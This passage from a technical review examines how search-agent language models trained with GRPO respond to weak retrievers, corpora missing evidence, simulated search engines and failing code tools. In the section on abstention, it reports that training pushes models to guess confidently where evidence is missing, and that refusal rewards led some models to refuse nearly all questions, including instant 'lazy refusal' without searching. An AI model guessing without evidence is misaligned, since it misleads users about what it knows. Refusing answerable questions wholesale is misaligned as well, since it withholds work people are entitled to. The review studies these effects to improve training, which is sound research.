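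BM25 did poorly in *BrowseComp-Plus* partly because of its settings. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) adjusted how BM25 weighs repeated words and document length, retrieved up to 1,000 documents per query instead of five, and gave the model separate tools for browsing the ranking and reading documents. GPT-5 with BM25 then reached 74.6 percent accuracy, slightly above the 73.0 percent they calculated for the original system with the stronger retriever. Adjusting the BM25 settings alone raised accuracy by 18 percent over the defaults.

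Those settings suit documents that average more than 5,000 words, so they might not help with Jin and colleagues' short Wikipedia passages. But the number of results matters there too, because a model that gets only three passages per search has to search again whenever the right one ranks fourth. Giving it ten might have reduced the number of searches without changing the retriever.

Training with BM25 doesn't always mean training with poor search, because the corpus also affects which engine is weak. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently outperforms retrievers built on language models, the reverse of the *BrowseComp-Plus* result. One reason it gives is that the vector-based retrievers mainly encode the beginning of each document. This works well in *BrowseComp-Plus*, where answers often appear early, but badly in *SAGE*, where documents are longer and evidence is more spread out.

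Models also search many times when the search engine is good but their queries are poor. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six models on the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions, all with Qwen3-Embedding-8B for retrieval. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1 percent correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0 percent correctly with a median of 33 searches. For every model, unsuccessful trajectories were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones.

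Models may search more when they answer incorrectly because difficult questions could cause both more searches and more errors. Liu and colleagues therefore compared different models on the same question. When some models answered correctly and others didn't, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. Accuracy depended on finding the documents that contained the answer. On the 366 questions where some models found at least one such document and others found none, the models that found one were right 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent.

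Liu and colleagues call high search volume "a symptom of a failing trajectory", though they note that this is an association. Failure leads to more searching at least as much as the reverse. Depending on the model, 77.5 to 93.6 percent of the searches found no new evidence. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches per question would preserve at most 86 to 92 percent of each model's accuracy.

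This complicates Jin and colleagues' interpretation of the BM25 training curve, which is that the model searches more often to compensate for limited retrieval quality. The model did score far better than the one that stopped searching (0.352 against 0.241), but that difference measures the value of having BM25 at all and doesn't show whether the third or fourth search was worth making. Limiting the trained model to one search, then two, and measuring the loss of accuracy each time would show which additional searches help.

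### Changing the search engine after training

Jin and colleagues also took the models trained with BM25, approximate E5 and exact E5 and tested each with all three engines and with Google. The test had 512 questions, including the whole of Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. These are the EM scores on Bamboogle:

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Approximate E5 | Exact E5 | Google |
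|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.496 |
| Approximate E5 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.528 |
| Exact E5 | 0.312 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.560 |

The search engine used in testing affects the score much more than the one used in training. When tested with exact E5, the model trained with BM25 scores 0.424, the same as the model trained with exact E5. When tested with BM25, the E5-trained model beats the BM25-trained one by only four questions. Much of the gap between BM25 and E5 in the main experiment is therefore probably due to poorer search during the test rather than a lasting weakness in the model trained with BM25.

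The other two question sets support this less clearly. On 189 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, average EM was 0.254 with BM25 and 0.582 with Google. The BM25-trained model reached 0.540 with Google, compared with 0.603 for each of the others, so training with BM25 may have made it somewhat worse after all. On GPQA, 198 graduate-level science questions, the search engine made little difference. Average EM was 0.295 with BM25 and 0.313 with Google, and the model trained with exact E5 did slightly worse with Google than with BM25.

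The published table has no row for the model trained with random passages, so it doesn't show whether that model would keep avoiding search once search works. Finding out would require no further training, only a test of the finished model with a better engine. The prompt would still offer the search tool, so the model could in principle start using it again. On Bamboogle, it scored 0.234 without searching, while the other models scored between 0.496 and 0.560 with Google. If it still scored about 0.234 with Google and made no searches, its avoidance would have persisted after the tool was fixed.

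## Search corpora with missing documents

A retriever can rank only the documents in its corpus. If the article that answers a question is missing, even exact E5 search returns the three nearest passages, which may cover a related topic or another person with the same name. Better keywords might help a weak retriever find the right article on a second try, but they can't help if the article is missing.

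An incomplete corpus also makes some questions impossible to research and leaves others unaffected, whereas random passages are useless for every question. The model can't distinguish the affected questions from the others before it searches.

### Gaps in the 2018 Wikipedia corpus

Many search-agent experiments use the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages of 100 words. Questions written from a different copy may depend on articles that this one lacks. *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026) reports that a 2019 copy split the same way has 22.2 million passages, and that many papers on search agents don't specify which copy they use or how they cleaned it.

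Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the 2018 corpus for the supporting documents listed with the training and validation questions of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, a third dataset of questions that combine facts from several documents. The corpus was missing 295,331 of them. Of the 9,000 questions they had sampled for training, 3,321 (37 percent) lacked evidence that a search could retrieve.

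They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on these questions, sampling eight trajectories for each and allowing up to four rounds of searching. With the outcome reward from *Search-R1*, the model still answered about half of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once.

| Result of the eight trajectories | Questions | Reward signal under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1,624 | None |
| Some correct, some wrong | 866 | Yes |
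| All correct | 831 | None |

The 866 mixed groups come from about 10 percent of the training questions but probably supply a larger share of the reward signal. Even if all the other 5,679 questions produced mixed groups, these 866 would make up 13 percent of all mixed groups. Zhao and colleagues found between 698 and 890 such groups with three other training methods, so the problem isn't specific to one algorithm.

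They suggest that these correct answers may largely be guesses from parametric memory. The outcome reward gives such guesses full credit. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward is the same whether the model bases its answer on evidence, answers directly from memory, or recalls the answer after a pointless search.

Memory may not explain all of the correct answers. The model got 25 percent of the 3,321 questions right in all eight trajectories. Without search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers about 20 percent of HotpotQA questions, 25 percent of 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 percent of MuSiQue, according to Cheng and colleagues. Qwen3-8B may remember more, but some answers probably came from other articles that mention the same fact. Some questions may also need two documents and be missing only one, which makes the answer easier to guess.

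### Why a group needs both right and wrong answers

When all eight trajectories are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. The 1,624 questions that the model always got wrong therefore used computing time but provided no learning signal.

It takes very little luck to produce a mixed group. If each trajectory has a chance *p* of being correct, independently of the others, the probability of a mixed group of eight is

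$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

If each of eight trajectories is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance that the group contains both correct and wrong answers is 34 percent at *p* = 0.05, 83 percent at *p* = 0.2, and 99 percent at *p* = 0.5. Correct trajectories also get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so a single lucky guess can be strongly reinforced.

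### When lucky answers discourage searching

Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and the corpus has no article on the director. In six of eight trajectories, the model searches, finds an article about someone else with the same name, and gives that person's birthplace. In the other two, it answers correctly from memory. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each direct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each trajectory with a search has −0.58. The update makes searching less likely, even though the queries were sensible and the retriever worked correctly.

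This happens only if some trajectories answer without searching and the failed searches make the answers worse. If the model ignored the irrelevant article and recalled the birthplace as often after searching as without searching, neither searching nor answering directly would have an advantage on average.

Suppose the model must say which of two films came out first, but the corpus has no article about one of them. All eight trajectories search once, find the other film's date, and guess. Five guess correctly and receive an advantage of +0.77 each, while three guess wrongly and receive −1.29 each. These advantages cancel out, so there is no overall push for or against searching. The update instead reinforces whatever wording or reasoning came before the lucky guesses.

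Only the first example favours avoidance, and it is probably the less common case. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many of the 866 groups included a trajectory without a search, but they prompt the model to base its answer strictly on what it retrieves. The released *Search-R1* model couldn't produce a group like the one in the first example, because it searches on every question, including the 27.6 percent that *AdaSearch* found it could answer from memory.

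Searching also remains worthwhile because of the questions whose evidence is intact. In the earlier break-even example, a tool that misleads the model when it fails was worth calling if it succeeded more than 25 percent of the time. If 37 percent of questions have no retrievable evidence, a search can still succeed on up to 63 percent of all questions. The model can't tell in advance which questions lack evidence, so searching may remain the better general policy even though it fails on more than a third of all questions.

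### What restoring the documents changed

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to make a second corpus, Wiki-fixed, and retrained the model with four methods. Unlike *Search-R1*, the other three also judge individual steps:

- GiGPO compares steps from different trajectories that reached similar points.
- IGPO rewards a step for raising the model's probability of producing the reference answer.
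- Tree-GRPO compares trajectories that branch from the same beginning.

As a control, they removed the 3,321 questions with missing evidence and trained on the rest with each corpus. The table gives average EM in percent on 4,125 test questions. All models searched Wiki-fixed during the test, so the differences come from training. The middle column shows the range across the two training corpora.

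| Method | Trained on the 2018 corpus, all questions | Trained on answerable questions only | Trained on Wiki-fixed, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

Training on Wiki-fixed, which restores the missing documents, improved accuracy by 2.1 to 5.8 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm, which is only partly right. The four models trained on the 2018 corpus are within 1.5 points of each other, but those trained on Wiki-fixed differ by up to 4.9 points, more than GiGPO or Tree-GRPO gained from the restored documents.

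The control is strong evidence that the missing documents caused the loss. When every training question was answerable, changing the corpus changed scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. The direction of that change is unclear because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which corpus produced which score for three of the four methods.

The control also suggests that training on the unanswerable questions hurt performance. Removing them cut the training set by more than a third, but every method scored at least 1.4 points higher than when it trained on all the questions with the 2018 corpus. Restoring the missing documents instead of dropping the questions improved three methods further, probably because they had more useful questions to learn from. Zhao and colleagues seem to have trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. *SearchGym* (2026)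 avoids the problem by generating questions that its own corpus can answer.

The drop in scores was mostly on the kinds of questions used in training. With the *Search-R1* method, the model trained on the 2018 corpus scored 9.8 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about 7 points lower on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions that wasn't part of the training data, it scored only 0.2 points lower. The model may have had less practice at combining documents, since a general loss of search ability would probably have lowered its PopQA score more.

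Missing documents lowered scores even more during testing. The score of the *Search-R1* model trained on Wiki-fixed fell from 49.5 to 39.9 percent when it had to search the 2018 corpus. It searched about as often in both tests (1.72 and 1.74 times per question), so it didn't compensate for the missing evidence by searching more.

### Search counts after training

If missing documents caused models to avoid searching, models trained on the 2018 corpus should search less. The next table compares the two corpora, again with every model tested on Wiki-fixed. The last column gives the range when Zhao and colleagues trained on the complete corpus with batches of 64 to 512 questions instead of 32.

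| Method | Searches after training on the 2018 corpus | Searches after training on Wiki-fixed | Wiki-fixed with larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.23 | 1.72 | 1.63–2.05 |
| GiGPO | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.31–1.51 |
| IGPO | 1.67 | 2.99 | 1.47–1.56 |
| Tree-GRPO | 1.79 | 2.07 | 1.59–2.06 |

Three of the methods searched less after training on the incomplete corpus, while *Search-R1* searched more. The drop for IGPO was large, plausibly because IGPO rewards individual searches that make the reference answer more likely, and a search for a missing document will rarely do that.

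But IGPO's count fell just as far on the complete corpus when the batch size changed. The lower counts for GiGPO and Tree-GRPO are also within the range that batch size alone can produce. The higher count for Search-R1 is slightly outside its range, but avoidance would have lowered the count.

None of the models came close to giving up searching, although a model that averages more than one search per question may still answer some questions without searching. The experiments show that missing documents corrupt the reward signal and lower accuracy, but not that models learn to avoid searching.

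### Guessing instead of admitting that evidence is missing

A model that can't find the evidence could also decline to answer. Exact match gives this the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how training changes whether a model answers or abstains when the answer is missing from the corpus. They hid the passage containing the answer, then kept querying the retriever and hid any others that revealed it. This is stricter than checking only for the listed supporting document, because other passages may also contain the answer. With a prompt that allowed abstention, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47 percent of these questions before training. In three runs with the *Search-R1* recipe, abstention fell to between 3 and 14 percent within 100 steps.

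The training questions in these runs were answerable, so a model can become less likely to abstain without training on questions whose evidence is missing. But the original 47 percent overstates how well the model recognised missing evidence, because every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

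One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer while giving 0 for abstaining. If *p* is the chance that an answer is correct, answering then has the higher expected reward only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, the model should answer if it has more than about a 9 percent chance of being right. Standard GRPO doesn't preserve this threshold, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two trajectories abstain and six give wrong answers. The abstentions get advantages of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58 whether λ is 0.1 or 10, because λ cancels out. When Yang and colleagues trained models this way with λ = 0.1, the models abstained on 61 to 79 percent of answerable questions within 50 steps. Their own method does not divide by the standard deviation.

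In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they rewarded refusals directly. With a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing, a model trained by reinforcement learning from the start refused 99.9 percent of questions. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data had unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30 percent of the data, the same kind of model refused 52 percent of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47 to 31 percent. With the same mix, a model that had first imitated examples of successful searching refused only 2 percent.

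Zhang and colleagues got better results by making the refusal reward depend on how often the model could already answer each question. When training started from the model trained on search examples, this reward raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 56 to 66 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 55 to 53 percent.

Rewarding refusals could also lead to behavior that looks like tool avoidance, because a model can refuse immediately without searching. Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal". Yang and colleagues try to prevent it by first training the model on examples in which it searches at least three times before refusing.

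## Simulated search engines with adjustable document quality

Researchers can change the quality of a simulated search engine gradually, because they decide how often a search returns something useful. Swapping one retriever for another, or restoring missing documents, changes quality only in a few fixed steps. Researchers could therefore use simulators to measure how bad a search tool must get before a model stops calling it. The developers of these simulators mostly built them to train search agents without using the live web.

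### Why researchers avoid live search during training

Live search is expensive. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, estimate that a 200-step training run sends about 64,000 queries to Google, which costs $587 through a commercial service. Renting processors to run a simulated search engine costs between $18 and $71, depending on the simulator's size. *SearchGym* estimates that one pass over 30,000 questions takes 720,000 search calls, with eight trajectories per question and three searches in each. At the price Sun and colleagues used, those calls would cost about $6,600.

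Researchers also can't control what a live engine returns. Sun and colleagues argue that poor results early in training can keep a model from understanding the task, and that results that are too good later leave it little to learn. *REDSearcher* (2026), a framework for training agents on long web searches, adds that web-crawling tools often fail because of network problems or blocked access.

A third problem is that the same call may return different results on different attempts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this disturbs training. Suppose two trajectories for one question send identical queries, but one gets the right passage and answers correctly while the other gets an irrelevant passage and answers wrongly. GRPO then raises the probability of the query in the first trajectory and lowers it in the second, which makes each update noisier even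 if the effects average out over many trajectories.

### How ZeroSearch produces good and bad results

ZeroSearch replaces Google with a second language model that writes the search results. To train this simulator, Sun and colleagues had a model answer questions with a real search engine and saved its queries and the retrieved documents. A language model labelled each document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy if it didn't. The researchers then fine-tuned the simulator on these examples so that it could write either kind of document in the style of real search results.

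During training, the policy writes a query in the usual search tags. The simulator, prompted to act as Google, then writes five documents of about 30 words each. The word "useful" or "noisy" in its prompt sets their quality. The prompt also includes the original question and its reference answer, because the simulator's training may not have covered the facts. The policy's reward is an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between its answer and the reference, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

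In one published example, the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. The useful documents give the answer, Tom Dumoulin. The noisy ones cover prize money and time gaps for second place without naming him, so they resemble the near misses of a weak search engine more than the random passages that made Jin and colleagues' model stop searching. One of the useful documents also puts Geraint Thomas third, although he won the race, so documents labelled useful may contain invented details alongside the answer.

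### The noise schedule

Training starts with mostly useful results and becomes harder. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where *p*ₛ is the starting probability, *p*ₑ the final one, and *b* controls how sharply the curve bends. Sun and colleagues use *b* = 4. The table works out an example that rises from 0 to 0.5, followed by the three ranges they actually used.

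| Training completed | Example, 0 to 0.5 | Qwen2.5-3B, 0 to 0.25 | Qwen2.5-7B, 0 to 0.75 | Llama-3.2-3B, 0.25 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The noise rises fastest at the end, so the model spends most of its training with fairly good search results. In the 0 to 0.5 example, the noise averages 0.19 over the whole run.

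Even the harshest schedule ends with one useful search in four. That rate equals the threshold for a misleading tool in the earlier one-call example, but is well above the roughly 6 percent threshold in the example that allowed retries. ZeroSearch also allows retries, so there is little reason to expect its models to stop searching.

### Comparisons with Google and with other simulators

Sun and colleagues trained the same models with the simulator and with Google, then tested all of them with Google. The scores are average EM, in percent, over seven question-answering datasets.

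| Model | Trained with Google | Trained with ZeroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruction-tuned | 39.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruction-tuned | 32.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 33.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruction-tuned | 31.4 | 31.2 |

Training with simulated results evidently prepares a model for real search about as well as training with Google does. The claim that it does better is less well supported, because the differences are small and one of them depends on a suspicious number. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model trained with ZeroSearch scores 66.2 percent on Natural Questions, while every other search-trained model in the comparison, including the larger ones, scores between 40 and 44. If its true score were 41, its average would drop to about 29.4, below that of the model trained with Google.

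*SearchGym* retested ZeroSearch, using Wikipedia search and a language model to judge the answers. The ZeroSearch version of Qwen2.5-7B base averaged 39.9 percent. *Search-R1* models trained from the same base scored 39.7 percent with GRPO and 52.6 percent with PPO, so ZeroSearch's ranking depends on which *Search-R1* model it is compared with.

Fine-tuning the simulator also improved the policy's scores. A Qwen2.5-3B base policy averaged 28.7, 29.7 and 31.1 percent with simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters that Sun and colleagues prompted but didn't fine-tune. It averaged 32.4, 33.1 and 34.0 percent with fine-tuned simulators of the same sizes, and 32.5 percent with Google. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator therefore led to a higher average than the largest prompted one. Fine-tuning may have helped by making the documents look more like Google's results or by separating useful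 from noisy documents more cleanly, but the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

They also reversed the schedule, starting with the noisiest results and improving them. The base model's average fell from 34.0 to 32.9 percent and the instruction-tuned model's from 33.0 to 28.1. Most of the instruction-tuned model's drop comes from the same suspicious score. On the other six datasets, the drop is about 1.4 points.

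These runs may differ in the average amount of noise as well as its order. If the researchers reversed the schedule by swapping *p*ₛ and *p*ₑ in the formula, the average rose from about 10 to 15 percent. A third run with constant noise would help show whether a gradual increase is better than a steady mix.

### What happened to the number of turns

Sun and colleagues plot the number of turns during training for one model, Llama-3.2-3B base. The number fell sharply at first while the reward rose slowly, then both climbed steeply and levelled off. They suggest that the model initially made redundant calls because it didn't know how to use the search engine, then learned the format, and finally learned to find relevant documents.

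The first drop in the number of turns was not learned avoidance, because the number later rose while the search results were getting worse. If the run had been stopped early, the drop might have been mistaken for avoidance. After the rise, the number of turns levelled off, with no obvious rise or collapse in searching as the noise kept increasing.

This is consistent with the finding that weak search can lead to more searches. A model that searched until it got a useful result would need 1.3 searches on average at 25 percent noise and 2 at 50 percent. An increase that small, spread over the whole run, would be hard to separate from everything else the model was learning.

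### A fictional world with a verified corpus

*SearchGym* instead gives the model an ordinary search engine that searches fictional web pages. It starts from a generated graph of about 3,600 fictional people, cities, organisations and other entities, with links such as a person's spouse or a city's country. A language model then writes a web page for each entity.

A link was kept only if at least 5 of 15 test queries retrieved its target page. A link could therefore pass even if 10 of the 15 queries missed, so the evidence can always be found, but a particular search can still fail. The roughly 41,000 questions built from these links each require 1 to 12 steps.

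The agent has one tool that returns short extracts with page addresses and another that opens a page in full. Training begins with simpler questions and later adds questions that combine several lines of search.

Because the facts are invented, the model can't have learned them beforehand. Its accuracy when answering directly (*p*₀ in the break-even formula) is close to zero, so skipping the search almost never yields more reward. This should keep the model from avoiding search even when search is mediocre. But because *SearchGym* both improves the evidence and prevents the model from answering correctly from memory, it can't show whether good search alone keeps a model searching.

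*SearchGym* reports a relative gain of 10.4 percent over *Search-R1* for Qwen2.5-7B base, but its published averages, 58.6 and 52.6 percent, give a gain of 11.3 percent. Nearly all of the gain is on questions that combine several facts, where the average rises from 49.8 to 60.0. On single-fact questions, the two models score almost the same, 56.6 and 56.4.

The order of the questions may explain more of the gain than the clean corpus does. In another run, the developers used the same fictional world but mixed easy and hard questions from the start. That model averaged about 52.9 percent over the seven datasets, barely above *Search-R1*.

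The reported 37.3 percent reduction in searches is relative to a different baseline, ASearcher-web, an agent trained on live web search. On two sets of difficult research questions, the *SearchGym* agent made 3.71 searches per question, compared with 5.92 for ASearcher-web, but opened 0.90 pages, compared with 0.07. Counting both searches and page openings, it made 23 percent fewer tool calls.

The agent read more and did better, so this isn't avoidance. It solved 49 percent of the questions in one set within four attempts, compared with 32 percent for ASearcher-web. In the other set, the difference was only 4 questions out of 103.

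*SearchGym* also shows its reward rising steadily, while *Search-R1*'s reward becomes unstable and collapses after about 160 steps. Its developers blame faulty rewards from the 2018 Wikipedia data. But they took the *Search-R1* curve from public logs instead of repeating the training themselves, and the two runs differ in their questions, tools and training software. The *SearchGym* curve also covers only the first, easier stage. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with restored Wikipedia documents is better evidence that bad data harms training, because they retrained the same model with the same methods.

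*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) tests fictional worlds with a better design. It trains one set of models on about 55,000 questions from such worlds and another on the same number of real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Both sets use GRPO and an E5 retriever that returns three documents per query, and each set-up is run with two random seeds.

### Hiding the evidence among distractors

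A corpus of 3,600 pages is tiny compared with the web, so a search engine over it has few wrong pages to return. *REDSearcher* makes its simulated environment harder by placing the evidence among tens of millions of documents. The collection combines Wikipedia with search results and web pages that the developers saved while constructing their questions, so it contains the evidence they used, including the intermediate facts, along with much irrelevant material.

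The simulated tools accept the same requests as the real ones. The developers give Wikipedia articles made-up web addresses that fit their subjects, so that the agent doesn't learn to favour pages with Wikipedia addresses.

In ZeroSearch, a random draw decides whether a query gets useful documents, whereas in *REDSearcher* a precise query finds the evidence and a vague one finds distractors. The reward therefore gives the model a stronger incentive to write better queries. But no single setting controls the quality of the results, which makes it harder to measure how a given failure rate affects the number of calls.

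Some of the generated questions are flawed even though the evidence is kept complete. Human annotators checked 500 questions, and a little over 85 percent passed. For reinforcement learning, the developers added an agent that checks each question, which they say cut the error rate to a tenth of what it was.

The developers built the simulator for quick early experiments and say that their reinforcement learning used real environments. During that training, average tool calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1 per question while the average benchmark score rose from 47.4 to 51.3. The model was probably cutting redundant searches. For a version of the agent that also handles images, the developers attribute a drop in turns to the 20-turn limit during training. Such environment rules can reduce calls even when the tools work well.

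### Giving the same reply to the same call

Lyu and colleagues use a language model to simulate the replies of many kinds of tools, from database utilities to newsletter formatters. Because the model could answer the same request differently in each trajectory, they keep a record of earlier calls and replies for each task. If a new call is equivalent to one in the record, the simulator gives a consistent reply. Otherwise, it writes a new reply and adds it to the record.

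The record stays small enough to fit in the simulator's prompt. With 16 trajectories and 10 calls in each, it could hold at most 160 entries, and after training it averaged 30. Lyu and colleagues say the record greatly improves stability, but they don't report a run without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. A simulator with 235 billion parameters did no better than one with 30 billion.

Consistency also matters for retries. If ZeroSearch makes a fresh draw for every search, a model that gets noisy documents can repeat the query and may receive useful ones, so training could reward pointless repetition. A real search engine is more likely to return the same passages, as BM25 did in the Altamont example. With a record like Lyu and colleagues', repeating a failed call wouldn't help, and the model would have to change its query or try something else.

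### Simulated results that change which tool a model uses

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares reinforcement learning in a simulator with training on a live search engine. It counts calls to a search tool, which returns short extracts, and to a second tool that retrieves a page's contents. The simulator is designed to leave details out of its extracts, so the agent has to open pages to find them.

| Calls per trajectory | Start of training | After simulated search | After live search |
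|---|---|---|---|
| Search | About 5 | About 3.5 | About 3.5 |
| Page retrieval | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

On the test questions, the agent trained in the simulator reached an F1 score of 50.3 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for the one trained on live search. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the difference in page retrieval to the live extracts, which often contain enough information that the agent learns to skip the page.

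The page tool didn't have to become unreliable for the model to call it less. Its value depended on what the search tool had already supplied. The two environments probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the extracts caused the difference.

### What simulation can and can't settle

The simplest test of avoidance would train copies of one model at several constant noise levels, from 0 to 100 percent, and count their searches. ZeroSearch can control the noise level, but Sun and colleagues report the number of turns for only one model under one schedule of rising noise. Another missing experiment would start with a bad tool and improve it during training. Their reversed schedule comes close, but it started with at most 25 percent noise, which is probably far too little to make a model stop searching.

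Any threshold found this way might not hold for a real search engine, because the simulator produces a different kind of noise. A real engine may return an outdated page, an advertisement or a convincing article about the wrong person, whereas ZeroSearch's noisy documents come from a model that is given the correct answer and instructed to be unhelpful. The policy might learn to recognise these documents by their style. Because the simulator is given the answer, its useful documents can also include it even when the query is poor, which would make searching more rewarding than it is with a real engine.

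*Search-GRT* (2026) avoids invented text by keeping a real search engine and restricting it to highly relevant documents during training. The same approach could make results worse in a controlled way by removing some relevant documents and leaving the distractors.

If a model performs well with real search after training with a simulator, that doesn't prove the simulator was realistic. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own search results during training, so it receives no outside information, but it can still use real search in testing if the format stays the same. Much of what transfers may therefore be the habit of writing queries and reading results, which a model could learn from quite unrealistic documents.

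*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes two kinds of difference between simulation and reality: what an agent sees, and how the environment responds to its actions. Outages and delays are of the second kind, and most search simulators leave them out. ZeroSearch returns five documents for every query, even when the documents are noisy. A real tool may return an error or time out, and training with unhelpful documents gives a model no practice at deciding whether to wait, retry or continue without the tool.

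## Code execution errors, retries and the penalty on tool calls

When a program crashes or exceeds its time limit, a code interpreter usually returns an error message, and the model can try again. Retrying is often sensible because another attempt may fix the bug. But if the final answer is still wrong, training penalises every call in the trajectory, including the ones that worked.

### From a failed call to a worse policy

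Suppose a competition problem asks for the remainder when a large count is divided by 1,000. The model's first program calls an undefined function and crashes. The second has a syntax error, and the third tests every candidate one at a time and times out. The fourth prints the correct count, but the model submits that count instead of the remainder, so the reward is 0. Because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole trajectory, the fourth program gets the same penalty as the three that failed. In another trajectory for the same problem, the model writes one correct program and answers correctly, so the two trajectories together contain one rewarded call and four penalised ones.

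*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines the cumulative effect of many such trajectories. In the main run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter for 500 steps, using 16 problems per step and eight trajectories per problem. Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 39.0 percent at step 200, then fell to 26.6 percent, below the 35 percent of a reference model without tools.

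| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with at least one call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that executed successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct trajectory | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong trajectory | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model kept calling the interpreter even as a larger share of its calls failed, so this isn't learned tool avoidance. About a quarter of the later trajectories were correct, so these averages imply that failed calls rose from roughly 0.35 to 0.93 per trajectory, while successful calls stayed between about 0.8 and 0.9. The success rate therefore seems to have fallen because the model made more failed calls.

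### When the penalties outweigh the rewards

Tool credit is the sum of the training weights, positive and negative, on the tokens that form tool calls. If the sum is negative, the update penalises the model's tool calls on balance.

The main run used a multi-turn version of GRPO that averages the reward over turns instead of trajectories, so a five-turn trajectory counts five times and a two-turn trajectory twice. Take a group that contains both correct and wrong answers. Let the correct trajectories have *M*₊ turns and *T*₊ tool tokens in total, and the wrong ones *M*₋ turns and *T*₋ tool tokens. The average reward is *M*₊/(*M*₊ + *M*₋), and the standard deviation is √(*M*₊*M*₋)/(*M*₊ + *M*₋). Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the two advantages:

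$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{M_-}{M_+}} \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{M_+}{M_-}}$$

To get the tool credit, multiply each advantage by the number of tool tokens that receive it, add the two products, and divide by *N*, the number of tokens the model generated in the whole group:

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{T_+A_+ + T_-A_-}{N} = \frac{\sqrt{M_+M_-}}{N}\left(\frac{T_+}{M_+} - \frac{T_-}{M_-}\right)$$

The factor in front of the brackets is always positive, so tool credit is negative exactly when wrong trajectories contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. The share of correct answers affects the size of the credit but not its sign.

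Take three correct trajectories with 2 turns and 100 tool tokens each, and one wrong trajectory with 5 turns and 400 tool tokens.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 3 | 1 |
| Turns in total | 6 | 5 |
| Tool tokens in total | 300 | 400 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 50 | 80 |
| Advantage | +0.91 | −1.10 |
| Tool tokens × advantage | +274 | −438 |

The sum is −164, so the update penalises tool calls on balance, although three of the four answers are right. This can happen even when all calls are the same length. For example, each correct trajectory might make one 100-token call before answering, while the wrong one makes four. Each trajectory has only one answering turn, so every retry raises its average number of tool tokens per turn.

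Standard GRPO averages rewards over trajectories, so the sign of the sum depends on the number of tool tokens per trajectory, here 100 and 400. The sum is about −520, so averaging over turns reduces the penalty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports that the released code for Search-R1 and TORL averages over trajectories, so the same kind of imbalance could arise there.

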